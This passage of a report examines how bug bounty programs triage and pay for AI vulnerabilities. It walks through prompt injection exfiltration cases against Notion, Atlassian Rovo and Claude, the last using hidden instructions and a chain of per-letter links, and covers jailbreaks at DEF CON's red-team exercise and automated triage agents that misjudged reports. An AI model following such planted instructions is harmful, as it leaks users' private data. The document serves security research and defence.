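Well before the OpenAI closure, Bugcrowd (2023) announced that it was adding language model vulnerabilities to the taxonomy its engineers use to rate reports. Bugcrowd's *Defining and prioritizing AI vulnerabilities for security testing* explains that the new categories overlap with a widely used industry list of risks in language model applications. PromptArmor still considers prompt injection reports hard to classify because the attacks exploit systems in so many ways. The log page attack, for instance, combines an injection with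 a web page that loads untrusted images, and a triager who classifies it as an injection may never test the page.

Bugcrowd uses "AI triage" in a different sense, to mean using AI models to predict duplicates and move critical reports forward faster, with human experts checking the results.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty comes closer to specialist triage. OpenAI has said its own safety and security bounty teams triage submissions to that program and can reroute them between the two programs, which would help with reports that a platform triager doesn't know how to classify. But the program's data theft category covers hijacked agents, and its 50 percent reproduction rule would poorly fit the log page, where only the injection varies.

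HackerOne has been giving more of these decisions to AI agents. By November 2026 they were processing close to half of all reports, Lee writes, including clear-cut ones that they close as not applicable. HackerOne says the agents match or beat its human analysts on these simpler verdicts. But a human judged the Notion report simple enough to close in five days, and comparing agents with analysts would not expose a mistake that both make, unless HackerOne also checks closures against what vendors later accept.

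If a researcher comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews it. A second review is most useful when the reviewer has information the first reviewer lacked. PromptArmor's answers to Bugcrowd's questions did not change the result, but OpenAI and Notion recognized the flaws after reading about them.

Pen Test Partners suggests that vendors offer researchers a direct route to their security teams, particularly when the researcher doesn't want a bounty. Since November 2025, Notion's policy has instead been to send all disputes over closed reports to HackerOne's mediation service and refuse requests to review them by email. The policy also forbids researchers from discussing a flaw publicly without Notion's consent. PromptArmor's timeline shows neither a mediation request nor Notion's consent before publication.

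A vendor could keep those rules and still catch some mistakes by checking a small group of closed reports itself. If a platform closed ten reports a month alleging that an AI product leaks data, and an engineer who knows the product spent five minutes on each, the check would take 50 minutes a month. For Notion, five minutes would have been enough to insert one image and watch a test server.

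## Ruled duplicate: separate bugs reported as prompt injection

A valid, in-scope report can still earn nothing if the program decides it already knew about the flaw. For an AI product, that decision depends on whether the program takes the flaw to be the model's tendency to follow hostile text or the software that then lets data out. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (November 2025), the bug bounty researcher Joseph Thacker complained that some program managers treat reports that mention "prompt injection" as duplicates of each other, even though the bugs need different fixes.

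### How programs decide that two reports match

As Rao explains in *Does it matter who submitted the finding first?*, the bounty platform Cantina, like Bugcrowd, lets only the first valid report of an issue earn a bounty. The rule rewards speed and keeps a program from paying twice for the same information, but to apply it, people must first agree on which reports describe the same issue.

Platforms mostly decide whether two reports describe the same bug by looking at the fix. Anderson's *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports* advises Intigriti's customers to ask whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the second. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* offers a model policy with the same test. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* summarizes the test as "touch the code (or make a change), pay the bug."

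Bugcrowd usually counts conventional flaws by the number of fixes they need. Ten places where an attacker can insert commands into a database query are usually ten bugs, because each query needs its own change. Fifteen vulnerable pages that share three faulty parameters are usually three bugs, because one function handles each parameter wherever it appears. If an application has no protection against forged requests, 50 reports about 50 pages usually count as one bug, because switching on the protection covers every page. But if 45 of those pages were already protected, the other five would be separate bugs.

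HackerOne's documents use "root cause" in two senses. Its framework uses the phrase narrowly, to mean a defect that one code fix would remove. *Agentic Duplicate Detection*, which describes HackerOne's automated matching tool, uses it more broadly when it says that two database flaws at different addresses are not duplicates "even if the root cause (inadequate input validation) is the same." In the broad sense, nearly every prompt injection report has the same root cause, which is that a model followed text it should have ignored. A program that uses the broad sense and treats reports with the same root cause as duplicates will pay for one prompt injection report and reject the rest.

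A report ruled a duplicate also receives the same outcome as the earlier report, which is how one of the ChatGPT leak reports was rejected.

### Three bugs in one email assistant

Thacker illustrates his complaint with an imagined assistant that reads its user's email. The example is based on kinds of flaws he has found in real products. An attacker sends the user an email with a section headed "Notes for AI", and the user later asks the assistant for a summary. In each version of the example, the attacker wants the summary, which includes a login code, but the data leaves by a different route.

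| Way out | What the hidden instructions request | Thacker's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Image loading | An image whose web address contains the summary | Ask the user before loading outside content, or load images only from a few trusted domains |
| Sending email | A copy of the summary, sent to the attacker | Require the user's approval for every outgoing message |
| Fetching a web page | A visit to the attacker's page, with the summary in the address | Allow no web requests, or ask before each one, or open only addresses the user has supplied |

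Fixing one of these bugs does not fix the other two. A vendor that pays for the image report and closes the others as duplicates may keep emailing login codes to strangers.

Thacker estimates that in about 95 percent of cases the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after an injection, but he gives no count to support the figure. He also names no program that merged his reports, so we can't tell from his article how common the mistake is. It is easy to make, though. HackerOne's matching tool compares the type of flaw, the target, the method of attack and the root cause. Three reports titled "Prompt injection in email assistant" would match in type and target, and largely in method, since each attack begins with a hostile email. Thacker advises researchers to use titles such as "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent" instead.

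### How many of six reports should a program pay?

Suppose the assistant also reads calendar invitations, which strangers can send too. The attacker now has two entry points and three ways out, and researchers submit one report for each of the six combinations. The amounts below assume $1,500 per payable report, which is the sample payment HackerOne's AI guide lists for a medium-severity flaw.

| Reports count as the same if they share | Payable reports | Total |
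|---|---|---|
| The label "prompt injection" | 1 | $1,500 |
| An entry point | 2 | $3,000 |
| A way out | 3 | $4,500 |
| Both an entry point and a way out | 6 | $9,000 |

Grouping the reports by how the data leaves matches Thacker's fixes. Once the application stops loading images from unknown servers, the image attack fails whether the instructions arrived in an email or an invitation, so one fix covers both image reports. Likewise, one fix covers the two email-sending reports and another covers the two web-fetching reports. Grouping by entry point would fit only if the vendor could close the entry points, and it can't close email because an email assistant has to read it.

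The count changes if the software is built differently:

| Design of the product | Repairs | Payable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar share one image loader, one mail function and one web tool | 3 | 3 |
| One gateway checks the address of every image and web request | 2 | 2 |
| The calendar view has its own image loader | 4 | 4 |
| The calendar assistant is a separate program with its own copy of each function | 6 | 6 |

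Researchers usually can't see which design a vendor has, so they may reasonably submit six reports and let the vendor merge them. The vendor should then be able to name the change that resolves the merged reports.

Two reports about image loading in the same application can need different repairs. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes examples from Superhuman and Salesforce. Superhuman, an email product, already restricted where images could come from, but the permitted sources included a Google domain where an attacker could collect data through a form. Salesforce's list of permitted domains included one that had expired, and researchers registered it. If either company had earlier paid for a report that images could load from anywhere, the flaw in its list would still have been a new bug.

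HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* have a separate rule for the same flaw repeated across a product. A program normally pays the first three reports in full and gives a single discretionary bonus for the rest. If the program applied this rule mechanically to the email assistant, and the two image reports and one email-sending report arrived first, it would pay twice for the image repair and cover the web-fetching reports only with the bonus. The standards guard against this by awarding a full bounty to any later report that changes what the vendor has to repair.

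### When a filter makes six bugs look like one

The vendor might respond to all six reports by adding a filter for hostile instructions, or by telling the model to ignore them in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Thacker recommends such rules but says attackers can usually get past them. If the filter stops all six demonstrations, a program could argue that it made one change and owes one payment.

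Bugcrowd rejects this argument for conventional flaws. Much like a prompt filter, a web application firewall blocks suspicious requests before they reach the software. One firewall rule might stop ten database attacks, but Bugcrowd still counts the repairs needed in the underlying code, because researchers regularly find ways around firewalls.

Variable outputs make the filter look better than it is. If it cuts the success rate of each attack from 30 percent to 5 percent, a triager who retries a report five times has a 77 percent chance of seeing every attempt fail. On average, between four and five of the six reports will appear fixed. Variable outputs can also mislead the triager when there is no filter. If an engineer repairs image loading and then tries the email-sending attack three times, there is a 34 percent chance that every attempt fails, which could suggest that one repair fixed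 both bugs.

The engineer can avoid this mistake by testing without an injection, in this case by asking the assistant directly to write to an outside test address and checking whether it sends the message without approval.

### Two attacks on Atlassian's Rovo

Rovo is an AI assistant built into Atlassian's products, including the task tracker Jira and the document site Confluence. Two reports about it describe similar thefts, but Atlassian's fix for one addressed the entry point rather than the exfiltration path.

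loacker, in *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, describes a link that put an attacker's prompt into the victim's chat. When a signed-in user opened the link, Rovo ran the prompt as if the user had typed it. The sample prompt asked Rovo to identify a bird in an image, but the image's address had to contain the user's email address. When Rovo requested the image, the email address reached the attacker's server. In a recorded demonstration, the same method took a private API key from a Confluence page.

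Atlassian received this report through Bugcrowd on November 4, 2025. It paid $6,000 on January 6, 2026, and deployed a fix on July 8 that stopped crafted links from running an attacker's instructions.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which a user asks Rovo to organize some Jira tickets and uploads a guide that contains hidden instructions. Rovo then collects tickets and Confluence documents, adds their contents to the attacker's web address, and opens it. The attack worked even when an organization had switched off web search, because that setting did not disable Rovo's tool for opening web addresses. PromptArmor reported the attack on May 23, 2026, received a case number, and published on August 5 after two follow-ups went unanswered.

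A triager could easily have titled both reports "Prompt injection in Rovo leaks company data." In both, Rovo sent the data by requesting a URL that it had filled in itself. If Atlassian had blocked Rovo from requesting any such URL, that one fix might have stopped both attacks, and PromptArmor's report could fairly have been ruled a duplicate. But fixing the chat link does not stop an attack that puts instructions in an uploaded file.

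The Hacker News (2026) notes that neither disclosure says whether the July fix affected the file attack. PromptArmor wrote that Rovo was still vulnerable on August 5, four weeks after the fix, which suggests that the fix did not affect the attack. However, PromptArmor doesn't give the date of its last test.

There is no sign that Atlassian merged the reports. If it had, the harm could have gone beyond a lost bounty. PromptArmor's finding would have inherited the status "resolved" on July 8, and Atlassian might have stopped looking for the other vulnerability.

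The link flaw also deserved its own fix, because an assistant that runs a stranger's prompt after one click can do harm without sending data anywhere, for instance by changing documents in the user's name. *RovoBlast* (2026), the security firm Varonis's account of the flaw, divides such attacks into three stages: getting instructions in, evading controls, and getting data out. Varonis warns that blocking one way of getting data out does not remove the risk, because attackers look for another. PromptArmor had noticed a second possible route in Rovo, which displays images from the model's output, but did not demonstrate a full attack through it.

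A program could record each report's entry point and way out separately, and compare both with known issues. The entry point in PromptArmor's report would then have counted as new, whatever Atlassian decided about the way out.

### A flaw Anthropic said it already knew

A vendor can also rule that a report duplicates something its own staff found. In *The Memory Heist* (July 2026), the researcher Ayush Paul described how a website could make Claude reveal personal information. Claude adds a summary of a user's recent conversations to every new one. It can also search older conversations and open web pages.

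Anthropic had tried to prevent these features from combining into a leak. Claude could not put together a new web address containing private data and visit it. It could open addresses that the user had typed or that a web search had returned. According to Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, it could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and Paul used that permission:

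1. Paul's site told Claude that it had to identify its user before it could read the page.
2. The site offered a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the name by following them.
3. Each page led to further links, so Claude never had to write an address itself.
4. The order of Claude's requests spelled out the answer in the site's server log.

Paul obtained his own name, employer and hometown this way. The site showed the instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would not have seen them.

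Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally. It later stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages, which closes this route regardless of how the attacker words the request.

Some public evidence fits Anthropic's explanation. Ten months before Paul's article, Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, quoted Anthropic's developer documentation. It said the tool could fetch addresses found in pages it had already fetched, and it warned of a "residual risk" that data could leak. Anthropic therefore knew about this permission and, in general terms, about the risk of a leak. But the documentation doesn't describe a chain of links that spells out a secret, so it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic had thought of Paul's attack.

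### What a researcher can check

A researcher in Paul's position can confirm that the attack worked on the day of the report, note when it stopped working, and search public documents for earlier descriptions. But the researcher can't see whether an internal record exists, when it was written, or whether it describes the same defect. The researcher also can't tell whether the report made the vendor act sooner, which matters because HackerOne recommends a bonus for a duplicate that changes the fix or its timing.

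HackerOne advises programs to call a report an internal duplicate only if they can show they knew of the issue before the submission. The evidence, such as a statement citing an internal ticket or a redacted screenshot, should have a date and refer to the same root cause. Intigriti suggests that vendors give the platform's triagers a list of known vulnerabilities. If the platform receives the list before the report, it can confirm the date without showing the researcher anything confidential.

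A dated record of a known issue also has to be specific. Before launching almost any AI assistant, a vendor could open a ticket that reads "prompt injection may expose user data". If that counts as prior knowledge, every later leak is a duplicate, and the program is again grouping bugs by label. Google's page of known issues for its coding tool Antigravity has some of this problem. According to Willison, it lists data theft through injections into the browser agent as a known issue, which makes such reports ineligible for rewards. PromptArmor had found a more specific flaw. By default, the browser tool could visit a site where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. Removing that site from the permitted list is a small, separate fix. Because Google's list is public, researchers at least know in advance that they won't be paid.

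A program's prior knowledge of a bug can also become a poor reason to refuse payment if the bug stays unfixed. HackerOne suggests that programs pay a full or partial bounty for a duplicate report when the original bug has gone unfixed for more than 90 days if critical, 180 days if high severity, or 365 days otherwise. If Anthropic had known of the flaw since the documentation appeared and considered it high severity, Paul's report would have come after the 180-day limit. Neither condition is established, and programs don't have to adopt these limits.

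Researchers face a similar problem when the earlier report came from another outside researcher. According to HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports*, each program decides whether the later researcher may read the original. Cantina never discloses it. Rao, in *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree*, says an appeal needs new proof, such as a different root cause or a technical explanation missing from the original report, so a researcher who can't read the original has to guess what it left out.

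When Google's staff found an issue first, Google closes it as "Won't fix", the same state it uses for products working as intended. It reserves "Duplicate" for other cases. A researcher therefore has to read the accompanying explanation to learn whether Google is repairing the flaw.

### Bargury's case against reporting every injection

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, security researcher Michael Bargury objects to privately reporting each successful injection. He argues that blocking one prompt does little for users because another will soon work, often on the same day, and that calling the first one "fixed" gives customers false confidence. He compares injections to malware. Researchers share new samples publicly so that everyone can defend against them, and do not report each one to Microsoft or Apple as an operating system vulnerability.

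Bargury gives no measurements to support the "same day" claim, and finding another prompt may take much longer against the most resistant current models. But the exact delay doesn't affect his main point, which is that a report improves security very little if the vendor responds only by blocking the researcher's wording.

This supports rejecting many injection reports as duplicates. A hundred differently worded injections that all make the email assistant load the attacker's image lead to one useful fix. But Bargury does not oppose the kind of report Thacker wants programs to pay for. He accepts that vendors make risky choices by mistake, and says disclosures should be "about the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt." A report about the missing approval for outgoing email would meet that standard.

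The malware comparison is weaker when applied to publishing prompts, because a malware sample usually comes from an attacker who already has it, while a researcher's new prompt may be known to nobody else. Publishing it before the vendor has blocked the path for getting data out could help attackers more than defenders, especially if customers have no setting to protect themselves.

Bargury's argument also shows a problem with the rules for bypasses, which are new ways around an earlier fix. HackerOne treats a bypass of a resolved report as a new vulnerability with a new bounty, so a program that "resolves" injections by blocking wordings could keep paying for new wordings indefinitely. Dune, a blockchain data company with its own bounty program, typically treats variations and bypasses as part of the original issue and pays no additional full bounty. This controls the cost but gives researchers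 little reason to report that a fix has failed. A program can avoid both problems by keeping the original report open until it has closed the way out, and treating further wordings as duplicates until then.

### When the injection itself is the vulnerability

Thacker makes an exception for systems whose output is the security decision. His example is an AI analyst that reads a company's security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write text into the logs might cause it to ignore a real intrusion. The attack doesn't need to send data out through an image or email. A person could review every log entry, but that would defeat the purpose of the product.

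A company could prevent some of the missed alerts by letting the model add alerts but not suppress those raised by conventional detection rules, so Thacker's claim that no architectural control can prevent them is slightly too strong. This control would only help with intrusions that the rules recognize. For intrusions that only the model would notice, the vendor is left with the imperfect measures Thacker lists: better instructions, input filters and further training.

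Counting repairs is less useful here because one round of training may weaken many attacks without fully stopping any. Ten wordings of an attack in the same log field could reasonably count as one finding. A later report would deserve payment if it led to a further change, for example by showing that the filter did not check a different field. Without a separate component to test, the program would also have to compare success rates before and after the change to know whether the first report led to any improvement.

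## How consistent triage decisions are: Elastic's automated reviewer and a study of rejected reports

Published disputes show that triagers make mistakes, but not how often. Two larger sets of decisions give some idea of how consistent triage is. Elastic, which makes search and security software, compared an AI reviewer with its engineers' past verdicts. An academic team studied almost 10,000 public HackerOne reports.

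### More reports and the cost of reading them

According to *Agents vs. agents* (Kakavas, 2026), Elastic's HackerOne program received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. At that rate, six months of reports would take about 700 to 1,400 hours, the work of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 full-time engineers. Most of that time goes to reports that end up as informative or not applicable. At Splunk, Nitu estimates that a single report takes two or three hours, and a complex one five or six.

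Rice (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, reports that HackerOne as a whole received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, up 76 percent in a year. About 25 percent were valid, the same share as before, which Rice takes as evidence that the rise is not just noise. Triagers still have more work, because the figures imply about 5,000 more valid reports and about 15,000 more invalid ones than in March 2025. Volume kept growing, and Lee puts the third quarter 130 percent above the year before.

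Neither HackerOne nor Bugcrowd has published how much of the rise comes from AI-written reports. In *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, Aggarwal and Singh say only that the timing matches the spread of AI tools among researchers and that the increase includes both valid and invalid reports. Bugcrowd blames AI more directly in *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, which says the company's triage queue grew by 334 percent in three weeks around March 2026, "almost entirely from low-quality submissions." Bugcrowd traced many of these to novices using AI agents, automated pipelines, and firms that submitted thin reports from several accounts to train AI systems on the triagers' verdicts.

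Wordfence, which runs a smaller program, reports in *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) that the share of submissions whose researchers said they had used AI rose from 16 to about 66 percent. The figure counts submissions from researchers who used a model to search code and then wrote the report themselves, so it doesn't measure AI-written reports either.

Reports about AI products are increasing too. HackerOne (2026) counted 222 percent more valid AI vulnerability reports than two years earlier.

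### How Elastic's system reviews a report

Elastic built its reviewer on Anthropic's Claude:

1. HackerOne's AI screens each submission. Elastic's system takes only those marked for validation.
2. Claude summarizes the claim and checks it against Elastic's rules about what counts as a flaw. It then considers who could realistically carry out the attack, and whether they would gain any access they didn't already have.
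3. It checks the product and version, scores the severity, and decides whether a machine could reproduce the flaw. It recommends reproducing the report, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it or asking for more information, and then looks for bias in its own analysis.
4. A separate Claude process scores the original report before it sees the first analysis. If it disagrees with the conclusion, the report goes straight to a human.
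5. If the recommendation is to reproduce, a temporary machine installs the Elastic software and runs the researcher's steps.
6. The system posts its findings as an internal comment, and a human decides what to do.

Reviewing a typical report costs about $2. The system rejects around 70 percent of reports at the analysis stage, without running anything. When it tries to reproduce a flaw, it succeeds about half the time. The failures often involve an old, unpatched version or behavior that Elastic intended.

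The rules contain product knowledge that a general model lacks. For example, several Elastic features fetch web addresses by design, so a report that the server made such a request is valid only if the request bypassed a restriction or came from someone not authorized to make it. The system also uses Elastic's past acceptance rate for each category of report and requires stronger evidence in categories that rarely succeed.

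Elastic began calibrating these rules on a sample of 300 past reports. Its staff examined every disagreement with the original human verdict, added rules and ran the sample again. Over five rounds, agreement rose from 75 to 84 percent. Precision, which normally means the share of the system's acceptances that humans had also accepted, rose from 52 to 68 percent.

Elastic then ran the system on its full history of 3,317 reports and found errors that had not shown up in the sample. The system accepted too many reports of conventional injection flaws, such as those that let attackers run malicious database commands, and rejected too many valid reports of cross-site scripting. After further changes, it agreed with the human decision on 85 percent of 764 reports.

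That result may overstate how well the system performs on new reports. Elastic had calibrated the rules on its entire report history, which probably included the 764, and a system usually does better on cases that shaped its rules than on new ones. Kakavas writes that performance on new reports is "the number that matters."

### What 85 percent agreement leaves out

Agreement with human reviewers can be high simply because most reports are invalid. If 25 percent of Elastic's past reports were valid, as on HackerOne overall, an automated reviewer that rejected everything would agree with the humans 75 percent of the time and miss every real flaw.

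Elastic does not give the share of valid reports that its system rejects, which is the more important figure. Calculating it from the published numbers would require knowing how many reports were valid. The table uses the 84 percent agreement and 68 percent precision from the 300-report sample, and treats every verdict as either accept or reject.

| Share of reports that humans accepted | Share of those that the system would reject |
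|---|---|
| 20% | 62% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 30% | 12% |

Wrongly accepting a report wastes up to an hour of an Elastic engineer's time, while wrongly rejecting one can leave customers exposed and the researcher unpaid. Elastic argues that the system's accuracy affects "efficiency, not safety," because a human reviews every report. This is true only if the human examines the rejections closely, but the system is meant to let engineers decide in minutes.

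Kakavas also says the report's framing is the biggest source of wrong verdicts, for both humans and AI. In over 30 percent of analyses, early versions of the system adopted the researcher's language without checking it. A finished argument for rejecting a report could sway the engineer reviewing it in the same way. Nitu's system at Splunk has a stricter rule. It may call a report a duplicate or a false positive only with positive proof, and otherwise leaves the verdict incomplete.

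The past human decisions may also be wrong. If Elastic's engineers were right about 90 percent of the reports, a system that agreed with them 85 percent of the time could be right about 75 to 95 percent, depending on whether it repeated their mistakes or corrected them. If Notion had calibrated a similar system on HackerOne's verdicts before it reversed the closure of PromptArmor's report, the system's accepting that report would have counted as an error.

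Adding a second AI reviewer doesn't fully solve this, because two copies of one model can make the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability before a single test disproved it. In another case, the agents unanimously rejected a real memory flaw, and the finding was kept only because a human overrode them.

Human verdicts are an inconsistent standard even for conventional flaws. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 59 people repeated their severity ratings after nine months, and 68 percent changed a severity rating. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) examined four reports that each had two published scores, one from the bounty platform Huntr and one from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differed for three of the reports. The widest disagreement was over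 a missing password check, which one source scored 8.1 (high) and the other 3.5 (low).

Feng and colleagues also tested eight language models on 240 Huntr reports. The best result with prompting alone matched the agreed severity in just under half of cases, and every model overrated the severity of at least 45 percent of the reports. When a report left out a detail, the models tended to assume the worst case. Most of these models are now old, but Claude Opus 5.5 still inferred an account takeover that one researcher had not claimed.

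### The study of rejected reports

For *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports, including 8,542 that programs had accepted. They counted informative, not-applicable and spam closures as invalid, and asked GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model to classify each report from its text. They also trained RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, on four fifths of the reports. The table gives results for the remaining 1,989.

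| Model | Accuracy | Valid reports recognized | Invalid reports recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 91% | 28% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 85% | 44% |
| RoBERTa, trained on reports | 88% | 96% | 43% |

Because 86 percent of the reports were valid, a program that accepted every report would have been more accurate than both GPT-5 and DeepSeek. In an ordinary queue, where about 25 percent of reports are valid, GPT-5 would be only 43 percent accurate if its error rates on valid and invalid reports stayed the same. Public reports are an unusual sample because researchers and vendors choose which ones to disclose.

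The label "invalid" can also cover accurate reports. One report in the data described a real exposure of file paths, but the program closed it as informative because the website was out of scope, which a model could not have determined from the report alone.

Past examples helped much more than scope rules. For reports of information disclosure, the researchers wrote a list of common reasons for rejection and gave GPT-5 the three most similar past reports with their outcomes. It then recognized 86 percent of the invalid reports, up from 29 percent, and its overall accuracy rose from 78 to 89 percent. When they gave it the program's list of in-scope assets instead, accuracy fell to 70 percent. Elastic likewise found that using its historical acceptance rates improved its system more than any other change. Both methods make a model better at predicting triagers' decisions, including incorrect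 ones.

### Does reputation affect the verdict?

Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of reports that had similar text and described the same category of flaw but had received different verdicts. In 60 percent of the pairs, the researcher with the higher HackerOne reputation got the better outcome. In 25 percent, the researcher with the lower reputation did, and in the rest the two had equal reputations.

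Reports with similar text don't always describe equivalent flaws. The paper's example compares two reports of clickjacking, in which an attacker hides a real page under a fake one to capture the user's clicks. Palo Alto Software fixed the problem reported by a researcher with 8,342 reputation points. Kubernetes closed the other report, from someone with 44 points, as informative because no sensitive action was possible on the page. The reports could have deserved different verdicts because they concerned different products.

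Reputation also depends partly on past verdicts. If the scores date from after the decisions, they reflect the outcomes they were meant to explain.

In a second test, the team counted reports as borderline if RoBERTa classified them as invalid. Human reviewers had accepted 59 percent of these when the researcher's reputation was above the median and 31 percent when it was below. Zheng and colleagues interpret the gap as leniency toward trusted researchers.

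However, the paper's other figures explain nearly all of this gap without any special leniency in borderline cases. They imply that humans accepted about 93 percent of all reports from the high-reputation group (odds of roughly 12.7 to 1) and 79 percent from the low-reputation group (3.8 to 1). A rejection by RoBERTa cut the odds of human acceptance by a factor of between eight and nine in both groups. Dividing the original odds by that factor gives acceptance rates of about 59 and 31 percent.

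The reason the overall acceptance rates differ is an open question. Experienced researchers may find better bugs and attach clearer evidence, including videos that a text model can't read. Triagers may also give them the benefit of the doubt. A platform could separate these explanations by having two analysts judge the same report, with the researcher's name and reputation hidden from one of them.

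### What this implies for nondeterministic findings

Neither Elastic nor Zheng and colleagues tested nondeterministic findings separately, so applying their results to such findings is an inference. The results may still apply, because a triager who has seen an attack fail a few times often can't tell a false claim from an unlucky run, and the researcher's record is then one of the few other pieces of evidence.

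Suppose a researcher claims that an attack works 30 percent of the time. Before testing, the triager puts the chance that the claim is true at 60 percent if it comes from a trusted researcher and 20 percent if it comes from a newcomer. The table shows how those estimates should fall with each failed attempt, assuming the attack never works if the claim is false.

| Failed attempts | Trusted researcher | Newcomer |
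|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 11% |
| 5 | 20% | 4% |
| 15 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

After two failures, even a fair triager has good reason to keep testing the trusted researcher's report and drop the newcomer's, though one in nine such newcomers would have a working attack. After 15 failures, reputation barely matters. A single success that sends a planted code to the researcher's server would show that the attack works, whoever submitted the report.

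Heavy workloads push triagers toward the top row and make a researcher's reputation matter before anyone tests the report. HackerOne's routing system gives priority to researchers with a strong record, and Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) announces that newcomers without a signal score can no longer submit through the platform. The longer a newcomer's report waits, the more likely the vendor is to have updated the model before a triager sees it.

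Automation could let reviewers run more attempts, but the current systems are not designed for that. Elastic limits each reproduction script to five minutes. If each attempt takes a minute, an attack that works 30 percent of the time has a 17 percent chance of failing all five attempts. The test environment also has no internet access by default, so a feature that depends on a model hosted elsewhere would not run. Bugcrowd argues that a report without a reproducible proof of concept, or one that "can't be validated automatically," should not take up human attention. If the automatic check ran an attack with a 30 percent success rate only once, it would screen out the report 70 percent of the time.

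Rules based on past acceptance rates can also compound earlier mistakes. If triagers have wrongly closed many prompt injection reports, a system like Elastic's would require more evidence for the next one because the acceptance rate is low. A program could check for wrongful rejections by submitting test reports of known flaws with measured success rates, some from new accounts and some from established ones, and counting how many its reviewers reject.

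## Reporting a failure rate instead of an exploit: the 2024 DEF CON exercise and FLARE-AI

In a flaw report, a researcher claims that a model fails at a measured rate across many inputs and includes the data, so the triager has to guess less from a few reruns. An early large-scale test of such reports took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas.

### Two days of testing OLMo

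*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise, Generative Red Team 2. Participants tested the Allen Institute for AI's Open Language Model (OLMo) together with WildGuard, a model that screens out harmful requests and replies. Over two days, 495 people prepared 200 reports, and the organizers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. Staff from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes acted as the vendor and decided which reports earned money.

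The 2023 contest had rewarded single examples of bad behavior, according to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*. In 2024 participants had to show that OLMo departed from its model card, the developer's description of what the model is for and how well it performs. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* states that a report earned a bounty if it led to a change in the documentation.

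Many of the card's claims were percentages. One, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, was that the model would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single toxic answer is consistent with that claim. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* makes the same point about a system that behaves properly 99 percent of the time. Anyone can expect to find a failure within about 100 attempts with such a system, so finding one doesn't show that the documentation is wrong.

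Reviewers graded reports on three criteria, which AI Village's *Rubric* defines:

- **Significance:** whether the report showed a violation that warranted changing the card or the model.
- **Consistency:** whether a published evaluation already covered the behavior. Participants who contradicted an existing test faced a higher standard of proof than those who tested something new.
- **Evidence:** how the participant chose the inputs, what they did to them, and how much data they collected.

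### A small peer review for every report

McGregor and colleagues call a flaw report a scientific argument and its assessment a "mini-peer review". Beyond repeating the participant's steps, a reviewer has to decide whether the inputs fairly represent the claim, whether the participant judged the outputs correctly, and whether the resulting rate contradicts the documentation.

The panel couldn't do this in full for 200 reports in two days, so reviewers made quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed. They returned most submissions at the first stage, often with a standard reply, because the flaw was not significant enough. Later rejections addressed problems specific to each report. In spot checks, reviewers also found several submissions whose arguments did not match their own data.

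Reports were most often rejected because they gave only a working example of a known failure mode. The organizers already knew that people could get around WildGuard, so one more successful jailbreak gave them no reason to change the card. Participants needed evidence of a systematic weakness, such as a kind of prompt that defeated the filter much more often than the card implied.

Many participants were used to reporting conventional exploits and needed help reporting failure rates. In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley reproduces the feedback on one of his early submissions. The reviewers asked him to quote the part of the model card he was disputing and compare its stated failure rate with the rate he had observed, and he went to their table to ask what a model card was.

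After half a day of judging, the panel raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 tier for single prompts that produced a violation. It then reassessed all the reports and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. The panel stopped accepting jailbreaks for the lower tier because participants could mass-produce them. McGregor and colleagues still recommend small rewards for single examples, with limits, because they keep people working toward stronger reports.

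Farley's winnings match those of a participant the paper calls "the security engineer", who was frustrated by early rejections but eventually earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. For his first attempt at a $500 bounty, Farley ran 20 prompts 25 times each, and the reviewers asked for more data. One of his reports led to a new statement in the card that altering prompts in a certain way could lower the refusal rate for malicious requests from 90 percent to between 66 and 72 percent, roughly tripling the failure rate.

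The event's software recorded every prompt and output, so participants couldn't report their best prompt and hide their unsuccessful attempts. Platform triagers usually have no such record. The vendor may have one, but only of attempts made on its own servers.

### From one invented law to a flaw report

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single submission with a report about legal advice. He began by getting OLMo to agree with false interpretations of the law, but had to read each answer closely to check that it was wrong. He then asked about laws he had made up, which made the answers much easier to grade because any summary had to be false. When he asked about an imaginary Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation", OLMo gave it a bill number and described its purpose.

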